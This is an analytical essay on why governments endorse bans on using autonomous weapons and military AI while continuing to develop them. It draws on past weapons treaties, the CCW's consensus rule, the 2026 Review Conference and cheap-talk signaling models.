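# Why states endorse bans on deploying AI capabilities they keep building

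## What a ban on use leaves out

In April 2018, China's delegation to a United Nations meeting in Geneva backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but said the ban should not cover developing or producing them. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Wareham (2018) recorded China's position in *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against such weapons. The campaign added China, with an asterisk, to its list of countries calling for a ban, which then stood at 26.

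Other governments have taken the same position on other weapons. In 1925 they agreed not to use poison gas but kept the right to make it, and in 1995 they did much the same with lasers built to blind soldiers. Governments are now starting to do something similar with artificial intelligence in general, discussing limits on what the most capable models may do while still paying for stronger ones. The value of such an endorsement depends on why governments give it. The older treaties are a useful comparison because they have had decades to succeed or fail.

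### The steps from research to use

A weapon goes through a number of steps before it harms anyone, and a treaty can forbid some of them and leave the others alone. In rough order they are:

- research, which establishes whether a thing is possible at all, often with no weapon in view;
- development, which turns that knowledge into a design for a particular weapon;
- testing of prototypes;
- production in quantity;
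- stockpiling, or keeping the finished weapon in store;
- transfer to another state or to an armed group;
- deployment, which means fielding the weapon with forces ready for use;
- use against an enemy.

*The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen) describes a similar sequence from the 2018 talks, where the chair charted four points at which people could keep control of an autonomous weapon: research and development, testing and certification, deployment, and use. Some states wanted to add an earlier point for the political decisions that set a weapon's requirements, and a later one for assessment after an attack. The chart omits production, stockpiling and transfer because its subject was human control over force, and storing a weapon doesn't involve choosing a target.

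A use ban forbids using a weapon but leaves developing, making and holding it lawful, while a full ban forbids all of these. States have drawn the line differently in four treaties. The Geneva Protocol (1925), whose official title begins *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, was followed by the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) and the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995).

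| Does the treaty forbid it? | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | No | Not by name | Not by name | No |
| Development | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing | No | Not by name; weapon tests fall under development | Not by name; weapon tests fall under development | No |
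| Production | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stockpiling | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transfer | No | Yes (Article III) | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment | No | Not by name; the ban on retaining weapons rules it out | Not by name; the bans on retaining weapons and on military preparations to use them rule it out | No |
| Use | Yes, in war between parties | Not named in Article I | Yes | Yes |

The Geneva Protocol prohibits "the use in war" of poisonous gases and extends that prohibition to bacteriological warfare. It does not prohibit producing or stockpiling these weapons. Its parties are bound only "as between themselves", so they have no obligation under the text to a state that has not joined.

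By contrast, Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention commits parties never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. The article does not list use. The 1925 protocol, which the convention supplemented, already prohibited use, and a state that never acquires a weapon has none to use. The parties still addressed the omission at a 1996 review conference, where they declared that any use would in effect violate Article I.

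The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids that risk by banning use in its first article, along with development, production and possession. Neither of these two full bans lists research as a prohibited activity, and neither outlaws a substance outright. Whether a state may hold a substance depends on the purpose and the quantity. The reason is dual use, meaning that one technology can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. Medicine and protective equipment depend on some of the same knowledge as the weapons.

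The laser protocol is the narrowest of the four. It covers only laser weapons designed to blind permanently, whether as their sole combat function or as one of several, and it bans only their use and transfer. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol does not prevent development or stockpiling and has no provision for verifying that parties comply. A January 1995 draft, reproduced in Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), would have made it unlawful to "produce and employ" such weapons, with "produce and" in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. The article that states adopted that October has only "employ".

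### How one state can stop a protocol

The laser protocol and the talks at which China spoke in 2018 are both part of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), usually shortened to CCW. The convention itself contains only general clauses on scope, membership and amendment, and the rules on particular weapons are in protocols annexed to it. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by wars.

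Article 8 of the CCW sets out how new protocols are added. Any party may propose one at any time. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the UN Secretary-General calls a conference open to all states. The parties can also take up a proposal at one of their periodic review conferences, as they did with the laser protocol. The conference then agrees on a text and adopts it "in the same manner as this Convention". The protocol enters into force six months after twenty states consent to it, and it binds only states that consent.

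The veto comes from that phrase about manner. States adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote, partly because they could not agree on how to hold one, and the parties have worked by consensus ever since. The rules of procedure for review conferences refer delegates back to Article 8, which does not contain the word "consensus", but the practice is firm. A decision passes only if no party objects. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) points out that this allows a single country to block a proposal.

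Consent to each protocol is optional, so a state can block even a protocol that would never have bound it. It may still have reason to do so, because a protocol that a hundred other states had joined would mark the weapon as illegitimate, and a state that kept the weapon would have to keep justifying that choice.

The most recent example is from November 2026, when the parties met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention had 128 parties by then, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed through the last night. The majority first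 replaced the word "protocol" with "instrument", then allowed the instrument to mix binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal on screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

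A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to develop this instrument, and the parties have put off deciding whether it will be binding. Reports differ on how responsible Russia was for this outcome. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, names only Russia as blocking formal negotiations, while JURIST and Løvold also blame the United States because it preferred voluntary norms and worked to weaken the text. The decisive sessions were closed, so the finer details come from what delegates told reporters.

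States that want a rule strongly enough can negotiate it in another forum. Boulanin and colleagues recount that when the CCW's amended protocol on mines fell short of a ban, a parallel process outside the convention produced the treaty against anti-personnel mines. No state can veto a treaty made this way, but the states that would have vetoed it can stay out. Inside the CCW, the consensus rule makes any endorsement harder to interpret, because a government can support a ban knowing that another government will block it.

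### Why building can be lawful, and honest

In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that no rule of international law limits a sovereign state's armaments unless that state has accepted the rule. A government that joins a ban on use accepts a rule about its conduct in war, but it remains as free as before to produce weapons.

The founders of the CCW knowingly left out the production of weapons, which they considered a matter for another forum. They were adding to international humanitarian law, the rules on how armed forces may fight. Diplomats treat this separately from disarmament, the reduction of what armed forces own. In the preamble, the founders expressed the belief that progress on use might help the main disarmament talks towards "putting an end to the production, stockpiling and proliferation of such weapons".

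One legal duty does apply while a new weapon is still being studied or developed. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires its parties to determine at that stage whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. A state that has joined a ban on using the weapon would have to find that it does, but the article does not itself require the state to stop the work.

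Building a weapon under a ban on its use can be lawful but still hypocritical if the government plans to use the weapon despite its promise. Many governments could build without such a plan. Under Article 7 of the CCW, when one side in a war has not joined a protocol, the states that have joined remain bound toward one another but not automatically toward the outsider. A government that expects to fight a non-party therefore has a reason, consistent with the treaty, to keep the weapon. It may also need working examples to design protection against them, or want the technology for another purpose, as armies want lasers for measuring range.

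A government can sincerely support a ban and still build the weapon until its rivals give theirs up, just as a householder can vote for a law against guns and keep one until the neighbours hand in theirs. The comparison is too generous to states, though, because rivals watch and respond to each other's programmes. A government that builds as a precaution gives others a reason to build too, and may make the ban it wants harder to get. Its successors will also inherit the weapon, and may not share its intention to give it up.

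### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

The simplest explanation for endorsing a ban and building anyway is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. On this account, a government backs the ban because doing so earns goodwill without stopping any programme.

A second explanation is that norm entrepreneurs have persuaded or embarrassed the government into endorsing a ban on use, but no further restrictions. Norm entrepreneurs are people, organisations or states that work to persuade others that a practice is unacceptable.

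The third is hedging, which means supporting a restriction while keeping the capability in case others break it. The government really would prefer that nobody used the weapon, but it does not trust its rivals to comply and does not want to be the only one without it.

Cheap talk and hedging each explain why a state would endorse a ban on use and keep building the capability. Norm entrepreneurship explains the endorsement, but the building needs a further explanation. Perhaps the campaigners persuaded the foreign ministry but never reached the defence ministry, in which case the government as a whole might look like a hedger. The explanations can therefore be true together. A government would make the same public statement in all three cases, so only other evidence can help distinguish them.

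The most direct evidence of a state's sincerity is what it gives up. A cheap talker, meaning a state that endorses a ban insincerely, gives up nothing it wanted. It backs bans on weapons it never planned to have, or defines the weapon so narrowly that its own programmes are exempt. Cancelling a programme or admitting inspectors is a costly signal, an act that a cheap talker would be unwilling to copy. An offer of mutual inspection should also separate cheap talkers from hedgers, which keep a weapon mainly in case a rival has it. A hedger loses that reason when its rival agrees to open its sites, whereas a cheap talker will find some other objection.

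Timing also helps distinguish the two explanations. A government moved by campaigners should change its position after a campaign, without any change in the weapon's military value, while a government that was hedging should change its position after news about a rival. This test is promising but hard to apply to the American reversal on blinding lasers. In January 1995 the United States was the only delegation to oppose a protocol, and by September it supported one. Doswald-Beck places a Human Rights Watch report and letters from members of Congress in the months between. But that spring a Chinese company was also advertising a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes, so the moral pressure and the evidence that the weapons were spreading came at about the same time.

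Internal government papers can settle questions about motive that timing cannot, because they record the reasons officials gave one another. But an official who wants money for a programme will cite a rival's programme whether or not the rival is the real motive, and the resulting memorandum looks exactly like hedging. Governments also release these papers late. Historians can read much of what governments wrote about chemical and biological weapons in the last century, but most of the equivalent files on autonomous weapons are still secret. For those weapons, the argument has to rely on what states have given up and when they changed their minds.

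## What governments have said about military AI and what they keep building

Most of the governments that build military AI have refused to support a ban on autonomous weapons. In the lists Wareham compiled for the campaign in May 2018, China was the only one of the ten states in the table below that called for a ban. Seven others opposed negotiating any new international law on these weapons, and India and Ukraine appeared on neither list.

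The table gives a recent position and one weapon or programme for each state. The votes are on the UN General Assembly's yearly non-binding resolutions about autonomous weapons. Several of the weapons are loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they or their operators find a target.

| State | Position on a binding instrument | One weapon or programme |
|---|---|---|
| China | Called for a ban on use in 2018; abstained in 2024 and 2025; supported further "discussions" in late 2025 | Air force contest for autonomous drone swarms (2018) |
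| United States | Opposes one; voted against in 2025 and 2026 | Replicator, a 2023 plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems |
| Russia | Opposes one; voted against in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Lancet, a loitering munition in use against Ukraine |
| Israel | Rejected new law in 2018; abstained in 2024; voted against in 2025 and 2026 | Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars |
| United Kingdom | Rejected new law in 2018; voted for the 2024 resolution | Digital Targeting Web, a network announced in 2025 to link sensors and weapons |
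| France | Rejected new law in 2018; voted for the 2024 resolution | Pendragon, a planned army unit of combat robots |
| India | Voted against in 2023; abstained in 2024 | Swarm of 75 drones that the army demonstrated in 2021 |
| South Korea | Opposed new law in 2018; voted for the 2024 resolution | SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border with North Korea |
| Turkey | Opposed new law in 2018; abstained in 2024 and 2025 | Kargu-2, a small loitering munition |
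| Ukraine | Abstained in 2024 | Saker Scout, a drone that recognises targets with AI |

These systems differ widely in how much they leave for a person to decide. The South Korean gun can detect and track an intruder, but a soldier normally has to authorise it to fire. The Harpy, which Israel developed decades ago, picks out a radar and dives at it without anyone approving that particular attack. UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported in 2021 that forces there had used the Kargu-2, and that such munitions could attack without a data link to an operator. The Turkish manufacturer's chief executive denied that the Kargu-2 could choose and attack a target without an operator's command.

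Most of the ten states are building military AI without endorsing a ban on it. The United States, Russia and Israel are consistent, since they build it and oppose a binding rule. Britain, France and South Korea come a little closer to endorsing a ban, because they voted in 2024 for a resolution about the dangers of a technology they are developing. But that resolution did little more than arrange consultations in New York, so voting for it didn't commit them to a treaty, let alone a ban.

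Human Rights Watch (2024) named China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as heavy investors among the states that opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained. States that invest heavily are usually reluctant to accept new law. China is the exception because it has also called for a ban.

### China's ban on use and the weapons it covers

Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, traces China's support for a rule to a paper it submitted to the CCW in December 2016, in which China backed a binding protocol on the use of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), the diplomats' term for these weapons. China wanted the protocol to be "similar to the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons", which left production legal. China was therefore already seeking to restrict only use in 2016, rather than narrowing its position later from a broader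 ban.

In April 2018 China submitted another paper, which did not repeat the call for a protocol. China asked only for full consideration of how general legal norms apply to these weapons, and objected to "prejudged" outcomes that might hold back AI. But a few days later, on 13 April, its delegation called for a ban on use and said it wanted to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol. Kania describes China's overall approach as strategic ambiguity.

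The April paper also set out what China meant by a lethal autonomous weapon. It listed five characteristics:

- lethality;
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes in or controls the task at any point;
- no means of termination, so that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
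- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people expected.

Kania reads the paper as requiring a weapon to have all five, and on that reading it is hard to find one that qualifies. The Harpy looks only for radar signals and does not learn. A drone that its operator can recall does not qualify because somebody can stop it, and the South Korean sentry gun does not qualify when a soldier makes the decision to fire. Even an old landmine, which kills without supervision, cannot be called off and cannot tell a soldier from a child, would not qualify because it does not learn.

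Kania argues that a ban drawn this way could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise everything outside it, including fully autonomous weapons that lack one of the other characteristics. The Chinese military's own definition is much broader. Its 2011 dictionary of terms describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, which would cover many loitering munitions. Kania cautions that the entry is old and that military thinking has moved on, but she suspects that the diplomats and the armed forces had different concepts of these weapons.

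China may sincerely intend never to use a weapon with all five characteristics, though that intention would restrict its programmes very little. The Chinese military prizes centralised control, and Kania doubts that it would want to release a weapon it could not manage. She points out that commanders who hesitate to give their subordinates much freedom are unlikely to give it to machines.

On the day of the Geneva announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, meant to assess progress in the technology and explore new ideas for fighting with swarms. This does not prove bad faith, although the timing looks bad. China's diplomats had limited the ban to use, so a contest to develop swarms did not contradict them. The swarms also did not clearly meet the definition, since an air force would presumably want to be able to call its drones back.

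Kania suggests two other reasons for China to take this position. Ambiguity about the law would leave China free to develop the weapons while it professed support for the campaigners' cause. Supporting a ban might also put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces are more exposed to public opinion. She offers both as possibilities, and China could have either motive and still be sincerely concerned about uncontrollable weapons.

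In a 2022 working paper for the CCW's expert group, China reused the five characteristics from its 2018 definition to describe a class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and added a class of "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time. The 2018 definition had only implied that China wanted to leave room for highly autonomous weapons, and the working paper made this explicit.

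By late 2025 China's language had become more general. Its *Working paper* (2025), written for the annual meeting of CCW parties, called the convention the most appropriate forum for "discussions" on autonomous weapons and supported the expert group in continuing them, "with a view to achieving substantive progress as soon as possible". It also asked for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns". The paper doesn't call for a ban on autonomous weapons or a protocol on them. Most of it concerns other CCW business, such as mine clearance, so the omission isn't a formal withdrawal of the 2018 position, but it suggests that China was no longer putting much effort into promoting that position.

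### Votes in the General Assembly

The yearly resolutions are a more regular record than position papers. Governments vote on each resolution twice, in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained | For |
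| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained | For |
| Full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained | Against |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Not among the five against | Against |

Support hardly changed over these years, but the resolutions became more demanding. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the 2025 text called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing a set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that the 2026 text called on the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. None of the resolutions specifies what an instrument would forbid, so a government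 can vote for negotiations while planning to argue for a weak text.

The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), as did Britain, France and South Korea. A year later, after the presidency had passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, it voted no. The wording may explain some of the change, since the 2025 text was more explicit about negotiations. The United States had never supported a ban, so its 2025 vote did not withdraw support for one.

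Several of the fifteen abstentions in 2024 came from countries that felt threatened by Russia, including Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. By 2025 Poland was the only one of the six still abstaining, and none of them voted against. Countries at war or close to one may want to protect their freedom to build, but that doesn't seem to fully explain these votes, because the threat from Russia remained when most of the group stopped abstaining. Alliances and the wording of the resolution probably mattered too.

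China's abstentions were selective. In 2025 the Assembly also voted on a broader resolution about AI in the military domain, which arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. It passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, and China neither voted against it nor abstained. China did not oppose general talks on military AI, but it withheld its support from the text that pointed towards rules on particular weapons.

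### The Review Conference of November 2026

From 2023, an expert group had a mandate to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument, with every party's agreement. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. A year later the number of supporters had passed 70.

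In early September 2026 the group agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed, and describes this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to an advocacy group that wants a treaty, considered the group's report heavily watered down. Both descriptions can be right, because the group works by consensus and needed wording that China, Russia and the United States would all let through.

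Two proposals for the next stage followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Their proposal left the prohibitions for the negotiators to work out (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028.

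The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. The majority wanted a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. But by Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. One suggested edit would have replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", returning the experts to the task they had been doing since 2023.

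The majority tried several ways around this. On Friday afternoon delegates considered a proposal for a "framework protocol", which would mostly "specify" and "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where appropriate". According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. That evening The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. The last round of concessions ended early on Saturday 21 November, with the word "negotiate" changed to "elaborate".

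A mandate to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" would have settled that some conduct was going to be forbidden, even if the instrument's legal force remained open. A mandate to elaborate an instrument can end in either a treaty or a list of good practices. It is still a gain for the parties, because the experts now have to produce an instrument by 2028 and not just elements of one, though any single party can still stop them.

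The head of Russia's delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected that Russia was using the lack of instructions as a way to refuse. The United States had also preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the two countries resisted because they, like other leading developers, want more freedom to build such weapons.

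China's aim is less clear. Løvold and ABC News both report Russian and American resistance, but neither attributes any position to China. China may have wanted negotiations without pressing for them visibly enough to feature in either account, or it may not have wanted them and could stay quiet while Russia objected. Its 2025 paper, which supports further discussions and consensus, is compatible with both explanations.

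Opinions of the outcome varied with what people had hoped for. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might judge it less favourably. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country was one of the seven sponsors, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

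### American rules for American weapons

The United States has long preferred to govern autonomous weapons through its own policy, mainly the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise this judgment before the attack, for example when a commander decides where to send a weapon and what it may look for. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every attack, although people sometimes think it does.

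Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. Others, including certain human-supervised defensive systems, don't need this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. Because the first approval comes before development, the directive covers a stage that a ban on use does not. But the officials who grant approval work for the department that wants the weapon, and the department can rewrite the directive without consulting other countries.

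The international counterpart is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though China and Russia had not. Endorsing states commit to measures such as legal reviews, training, rigorous testing and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not set up inspections. It also doesn't prohibit any weapon, so a government can endorse it and build autonomous weapons without contradicting itself.

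### What the American and Chinese presidents have agreed

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also spoke of developing military AI in a prudent and responsible way. The nuclear commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the software that might detect an incoming attack, assess it and recommend a response. A president who relied on such software and had only a few minutes to decide would still satisfy the statement, though perhaps without having much meaningful control.

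The following year, the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, but China did not. The American vote doesn't strictly contradict the Lima statement, because the resolution covered whole systems and the presidents had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A new American administration had also taken office by then.

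Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the week of the Review Conference. It is known from the account of the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him putting it in three ways ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI):

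- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Read literally, the first rule would cover a single drone choosing a single target. The second applies only to major actions, and the third only to the moment of launch. Under the third, a general could order an attack by a thousand autonomous drones and take no further part in it. China's 2018 definition would allow the same attack as long as someone could call the drones off. Bessent did not explain what makes an operation major, or whether being involved means approving each target, supervising the attack or just starting it.

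The broadest version would also be hard to reconcile with the American position in Geneva. On the day Bessent spoke, diplomats there were arguing over a text that might have made human control a legal requirement, and the United States was helping to weaken it. The two positions are more consistent if Washington accepts the principle but does not want a treaty to define it. Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the AI competition, in which he said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

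Neither understanding limits what either country may build, and neither has a known way to check compliance. Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted it, because the same drone can be programmed to wait for an operator's approval or to attack without it, and a foreign observer could not easily tell which by watching it fly.

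## Cheap talk: endorsing a ban that costs nothing

When a government endorses a ban on a weapon it is building, other governments have to decide how much to believe it. Economists have found that a statement such as an endorsement can carry some information even when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. How much it carries depends on how closely the speaker's and listener's goals match.

### When a free message is informative

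Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who hears the sender's report and then makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the possible facts divide into intervals and the sender reveals only which interval contains the truth.

In the standard example, adapted to arms control, a number between 0 and 1 measures how much restraint a government is privately willing to accept, and every number is equally likely. Other governments want to match that number exactly, but the government would like them to accept 0.1 more than it does. It can't credibly announce its number, because a government at 0.5 would claim 0.6, and the others, knowing this, would discount the claim.

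Two vague messages are believable: "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The others respond to each message with the average of its interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A government at 0.2 wants 0.3 from the others, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to exaggerate. More generally, if the government wants the others to go further by b, the boundary between the two messages is at 0.5 − 2b. When b reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero and no message is believable.

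Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes of cheap talk. If both sides want the same thing, the sender can reveal the whole truth and the receiver can believe it. If their interests are exactly opposed, the receiver learns nothing useful from the messages, which economists call babbling.

An endorsement that requires no sacrifice should be more believable for some weapons than for others. A weapon that nobody can switch off threatens the army that owns it, so a government that promises never to use one is probably telling the truth. But if a weapon would give its owner an advantage, every government wants its rivals to think it won't use it, whatever it plans.

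### Sinking costs and tying hands

A government can make its word more believable by giving something up to back it. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed one way in the 1950s, which *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) describes as states tying their own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compared this with a second method, sinking costs.

A leader sinks costs by spending money at the outset that can't be recovered, for example on mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader breaks the promise. Fearon's example is audience costs, the punishment that voters or other domestic groups impose on a leader who backs down. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war.

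Fearon was writing about threats, where a state wants to prove that it will fight. A state that endorses a ban has to prove that it will hold back, but it can use the same two methods. It can sink costs by scrapping a programme, as the United States did with a laser weapon in 1995, or tie its hands by joining a treaty that its own courts will enforce. Either way, the act has to burden an insincere state more than a sincere one. A rich government could host an expensive disarmament conference and keep building, so the conference would prove little.

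A government gives up nothing on the day it endorses a ban, but it may give up a lot later if other states adopt the ban and it has to join. The endorsement's value as a signal therefore depends on how likely adoption is.

### An illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that endorsing a ban earns any state 1 unit of reputation, but a state that endorses must join if the ban is adopted. By joining, a restrained state would lose 2 units because it would give up some freedom of action, and a committed builder would lose 10 because it would give up a weapon it wants. A state that stays silent gains and loses nothing. If q is the chance of adoption, endorsing is worth 1 − 2q to the restrained state and 1 − 10q to the builder.

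| Chance of adoption (q) | Value to the restrained state | Value to the builder | Who endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Both |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −2 | Only the restrained state |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −5 | Neither |

The builder stops endorsing when q passes 0.1, and the restrained state stops when q passes 0.5. At 0.05 an observer would learn nothing from an endorsement, because both types endorse. At 0.3 only the restrained state endorses, so the observer could tell which type a state was. Above 0.5 the observer would again learn nothing, because neither type endorses. Even the restrained state thinks 1 unit of reputation is too little for the risk.

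The example treats the reward as fixed, which favors the builder. An audience that knew adoption was unlikely ought to give less credit for an endorsement. If it gave only half a unit, the builder would stop endorsing at an adoption probability of 0.05, and the restrained state at 0.25. Cheap talk therefore earns the most credit from an audience that counts endorsements without considering what the endorsers stand to lose.

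### What keeps the cost low

The most obvious protection is another state's veto. Under the CCW's consensus rule, q depends on the least willing party and hardly at all on the number of supporters. In 2018 the United States and Russia both rejected a ban, so China could call for one with little risk that it would be adopted.

Support also tends to be broader for a general idea than for a particular text. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research had counted 130 states that favoured a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but only 76 that had agreed to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. Some of the others may not have spoken, since only 49 countries took part in the formal discussions that March, individually or through a group. The 76 also include a few states that have not explicitly backed a binding instrument.

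A General Assembly vote can require even less of a state. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots calls that year's resolution "a modest approach" and regrets that it did not launch negotiations or arrange another round of consultations.

A narrow definition can also reduce the builder's loss from a ban. If the definition covers only a tenth of what the builder wants, the loss falls from 10 to 1, and the builder can endorse the ban even when adoption is nearly certain. China's 2018 definition, which hardly any real weapon would meet, could have had this effect.

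Negotiators can get a similar result by removing obligations from a draft. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), summarising Washington Post reporting, says that American and Russian officials removed provisions on ethics and oversight in September of that year. Neither country had endorsed a ban, but a weaker text is easier for every state building these capabilities to support.

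Without verification, a builder can join and cheat. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of being caught and loses its 10 units only if it is. Its expected loss is 2, the same as the restrained state's, so both types endorse at the same values of q. An endorsement would not show which type a state is, however likely adoption became. If the proposed treaty provided for inspections, a builder would expect to be caught, so endorsements would be more informative even before the treaty existed.

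Finally, tying hands works only if someone at home can punish a broken promise. China's courts and legislature answer to the Communist Party, so neither could hold the leadership to a promise about weapons. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in her 2008 article *Autocratic Audience Costs* that powerful insiders in many autocracies can punish a leader who backs down. But they may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to give up a weapon.

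Democracies differ less from autocracies when they endorse a treaty than when they ratify it and write it into national law, because the stronger domestic checks apply at those later stages. An American diplomat can endorse a treaty in Geneva without any vote at home, but the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it.

### Pressure on democratic rivals

An endorsement may embarrass a rival as well as improve the builder's reputation. Suppose the embarrassment is worth 2 units to the builder. Endorsing is then worth 3 − 10q, where q is the chance of adoption, and the builder will keep endorsing until q reaches 0.3 instead of 0.1. The builder gains these 2 units even if the ban never passes, as long as the rival refuses to endorse it and has to explain why to its own voters.

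Kania connects this possibility to "legal warfare", the Chinese military's term for using law in conflict. The military aims to gain what it calls "legal principle superiority" and to use "restriction through law" to delegitimise an adversary. A ban would suit this purpose because the Chinese government faces much less criticism of its weapons at home than its democratic rivals do.

China's record on cyber operations gives the argument some support. Kania notes that Beijing repeatedly denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while its armed forces built their own offensive capabilities. In 2017, China also reportedly rejected the final report of a United Nations group on information security, which contributed to the collapse of those talks.

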